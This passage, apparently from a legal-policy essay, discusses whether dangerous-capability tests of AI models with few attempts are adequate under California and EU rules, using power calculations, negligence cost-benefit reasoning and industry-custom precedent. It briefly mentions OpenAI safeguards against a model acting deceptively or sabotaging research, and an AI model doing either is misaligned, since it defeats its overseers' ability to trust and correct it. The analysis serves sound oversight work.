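An authority in California may have to work out for itself what success rate the test should have detected. If the framework says the model must not raise a novice to the level of a trained beginner, and trained beginners solve 40% of the tasks, the authority can argue that 40% was the threshold. It then has to choose a specific rate above 40%, and the developer can fairly challenge each step. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing separate scores for people alone, the model alone and people using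 the model, which would settle at least some of these arguments in advance.

### When nobody has agreed on a level of power

No law requires a dangerous capability test to have 80% or 95% power. Goemans and colleagues list the number of evaluation setups needed as an open question, so a developer can cite researchers from the UK government's AI institute as evidence that the science is unsettled.

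Their question, though, is how many different kinds of test are enough. The number of attempts needed to exclude a given success rate on a given task can be calculated. Sixteen attempts would have given the developer at least 80% power to detect a 10% success rate, and 29 would have given it 95%. Experts can reasonably disagree about which level it should have chosen, but ten attempts fall short of both.

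An authority could also use the developer's stated tolerance for risk to set how much evidence is required. For example, a developer might consider a mistaken release 100 times as bad as a delay, and initially think it equally likely that the model's rate of harmful responses is a dangerous 1% or an acceptable 0.5%. Under Kaur's rule, it would need 915 prompts without a harmful response. If the dangerous rate were 0.1% and the acceptable rate 0.05%, it would need 9,204. Few developers have published such a ratio, and without one the authority would have to supply its own.

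*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard of care for AI agents based on whether the developer built in specific safety features, because most judges and juries lack the expertise to decide whether an AI's outputs were reasonable. An authority could take a similar, more modest approach to testing and check whether the developer named a rate, calculated the chance of detecting a model with that rate, and wrote down why that chance was high enough. A developer that chose 80% power and explained its choice would probably meet this standard, even if the authority would have preferred 95%. This is easier to enforce than a minimum level of power, but a developer could satisfy it with well-written reasons for a poor test, so the authority would still have to evaluate the reasons.

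### When more attempts are expensive

Google DeepMind points out in its paper that developers can't run evaluations constantly. That is a good reply to a demand for a full assessment after every small update, but it doesn't explain why the test before a major release had only ten attempts. To justify that number, the developer has to discuss the cost of each attempt.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a contested definition of negligence that compares the probability of harm multiplied by its size with a second quantity. American courts that use this formula usually take the second quantity to be the cost of the missing precaution. Suppose each attempt at the practice server costs $1,000, and one in every hundred models that reach this test has a 10% success rate. Nineteen more attempts per model would cost $19,000 and cut the chance of missing such a model from 35% to about 5%,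 preventing about three mistaken releases for every thousand models tested.

If one in 1,000 mistaken releases caused $1 billion of damage, the extra attempts would save about $3,000 per model tested on average, and the developer was right to stop at ten. If one in 100 did, the extra attempts would save about $30,000, and stopping at ten was careless. The break-even point is about one in 160. These figures are invented, and they leave out deaths and the cost of false alarms. But they show that a developer can sometimes win this argument even when the test is fairly cheap, and that an authority needs some evidence about how likely a mistaken release is to cause harm.

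The developer's case is far stronger for laboratory trials. Expanding a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues from 77 to 430 people per group would take about 104,000 more hours of participants' time, or $5.2 million at $50 an hour. The trial's power to detect a doubling, from 5% to 10%, would rise from about 22% to 80%. Under the more pessimistic assumption above, that improvement is worth only about $58,000. An authority would do better to ask why the developer hadn't used a cheaper design, such as one that scores how far each participant got.

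*The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that developers will argue that the benefits of AI are so large that even serious risks are small by comparison. The paper warns against accepting that developers can forecast the benefits accurately but cannot forecast the harms. The argument from benefits also does not answer a complaint about test size, because the public loses very little of a new model's benefit if its release is delayed four hours for a larger test.

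### When competitors test no more

American courts have often heard defendants argue that they followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radio receivers were towing barges that sank in a storm. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but a federal appeals court still held the owners of these two tugs responsible, because radios were cheap and would have picked up the weather warnings. The court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

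The argument that the assessment was inadequate applies well to the practice server, because the better test was inexpensive and already existed, but poorly to laboratory trials, because nobody has yet run one with 430 people in each group.

Written industry standards get similar treatment. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American decisions and found that courts in tort cases consistently resist treating standards as decisive. According to an article in Lawfare, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety-related standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. So a developer that tests less than its competitors faces strong evidence against it, while one that tests as much as they do has helpful evidence but not a complete defence. These decisions concern compensation for injuries, so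 they are only an analogy for a European fine or a Californian penalty.

### When the developer applied safeguards anyway

A developer that isn't sure whether its model has crossed a threshold can treat the model as if it had. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as "high" risk for cybersecurity as a precaution. Neither company was relying on a negative finding for that threshold, so it hardly mattered how large its tests were. This is a developer's most convincing reply, provided that the safeguards work. The European Code requires signatories to test their safeguards more thoroughly the more the decision to release depends on them.

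But a precaution at one threshold usually leaves the developer relying on a negative finding at the next. When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it also concluded that the model didn't need the next level of safeguards. In June 2026 it made another negative finding, judging that Mythos 5 was below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. An authority could ask how large an effect had to be for the tests behind that judgment to detect it. To be fair, it would also have to consider the safeguards Anthropic already had in place for less severe risks, because they make a more dangerous capability harder to misuse too.

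OpenAI's precaution led to a dispute under California's law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research when its cybersecurity risk is high. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that they were needed only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests. Its experts agreed. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

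Most of this dispute is about what the framework means, which a power calculation can't settle. If the watchdog's reading is right, OpenAI needed the safeguards however well it had tested for autonomy. The quality of the proxy tests matters very much if OpenAI is right, because its negative finding is then what allowed it to leave the safeguards out. An authority would then need to know what OpenAI meant by long-range autonomy, which scores would have counted, and how many long tasks it had run. Nolan's account includes none of these details.

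The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. That ranking is evidence about what the model can do, and it would undermine a claim that OpenAI had good reason to expect a negative result, but it doesn't show that the tests were too small. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

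### Does someone have to find the capability?

One view is that a weak test isn't evidence of inadequate assessment unless someone later finds the capability it missed. Ordinary negligence law works somewhat like this. As another article in Lawfare explains, a person is liable for carelessness that causes harm. If the model can't break into the server, a short test harmed nobody, and an authority that pursues the developer has less time for dangerous models.

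According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to prove that models are dangerous, and he thinks a model that can't do the tasks in a dangerous capability test probably doesn't pose the associated risk. Neither idea implies that poor testing is lawful, and the second depends on the test being good enough to detect when a model can do the tasks.

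This view rewards developers for testing less, because they are then less likely to find anything. It also adds a condition that the laws in Europe and California don't contain.

The opposite view is that low power is enough to show that an assessment was inadequate. The same review reports that Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk industries do. If the law required that, a developer with ten failures and a 10% threshold would not have provided it, and the authority would have nothing more to prove. Ramakrishnan doesn't discuss sample sizes, but he gives a reason to enforce testing duties before harm occurs. He argues that lawsuits after the fact are inadequate and can discourage developers from investigating, and he calls for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to ensure that developers investigate properly.

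Treating low power as an automatic breach works well where a regulator has fixed the required result in advance, such as an upper confidence limit below the threshold. Without such a rule, it would penalize developers for some careful tests. A laboratory trial may have low power because a larger one would cost millions, and a skilled attack campaign may provide good evidence after a few attempts. Automatic breach is also hard to reconcile with the European Code, which lists sample size and power only as possible ways to show that a test is valid.

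On a third view, low power is supporting evidence, to be weighed with the quality of the attempts, the cost of making more, and whatever else the developer knew. This view fits the wording of the Code best, and American courts treat industry standards in much the same way. Its main drawback is that developers can't be sure beforehand how much testing is enough, and a company with a weak test can always offer another weak piece of evidence to support it. Goemans and colleagues leave the question of how to combine inadequate sources of evidence into adequate evidence to future research, so neither side could yet point to an accepted method.

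Other evidence of safety matters less when an authority alleges that a developer made a misleading statement. If a developer tells the public that ten attempts showed a success rate below 10%, that statement is false even if the developer has other excellent reasons to believe its model is safe.
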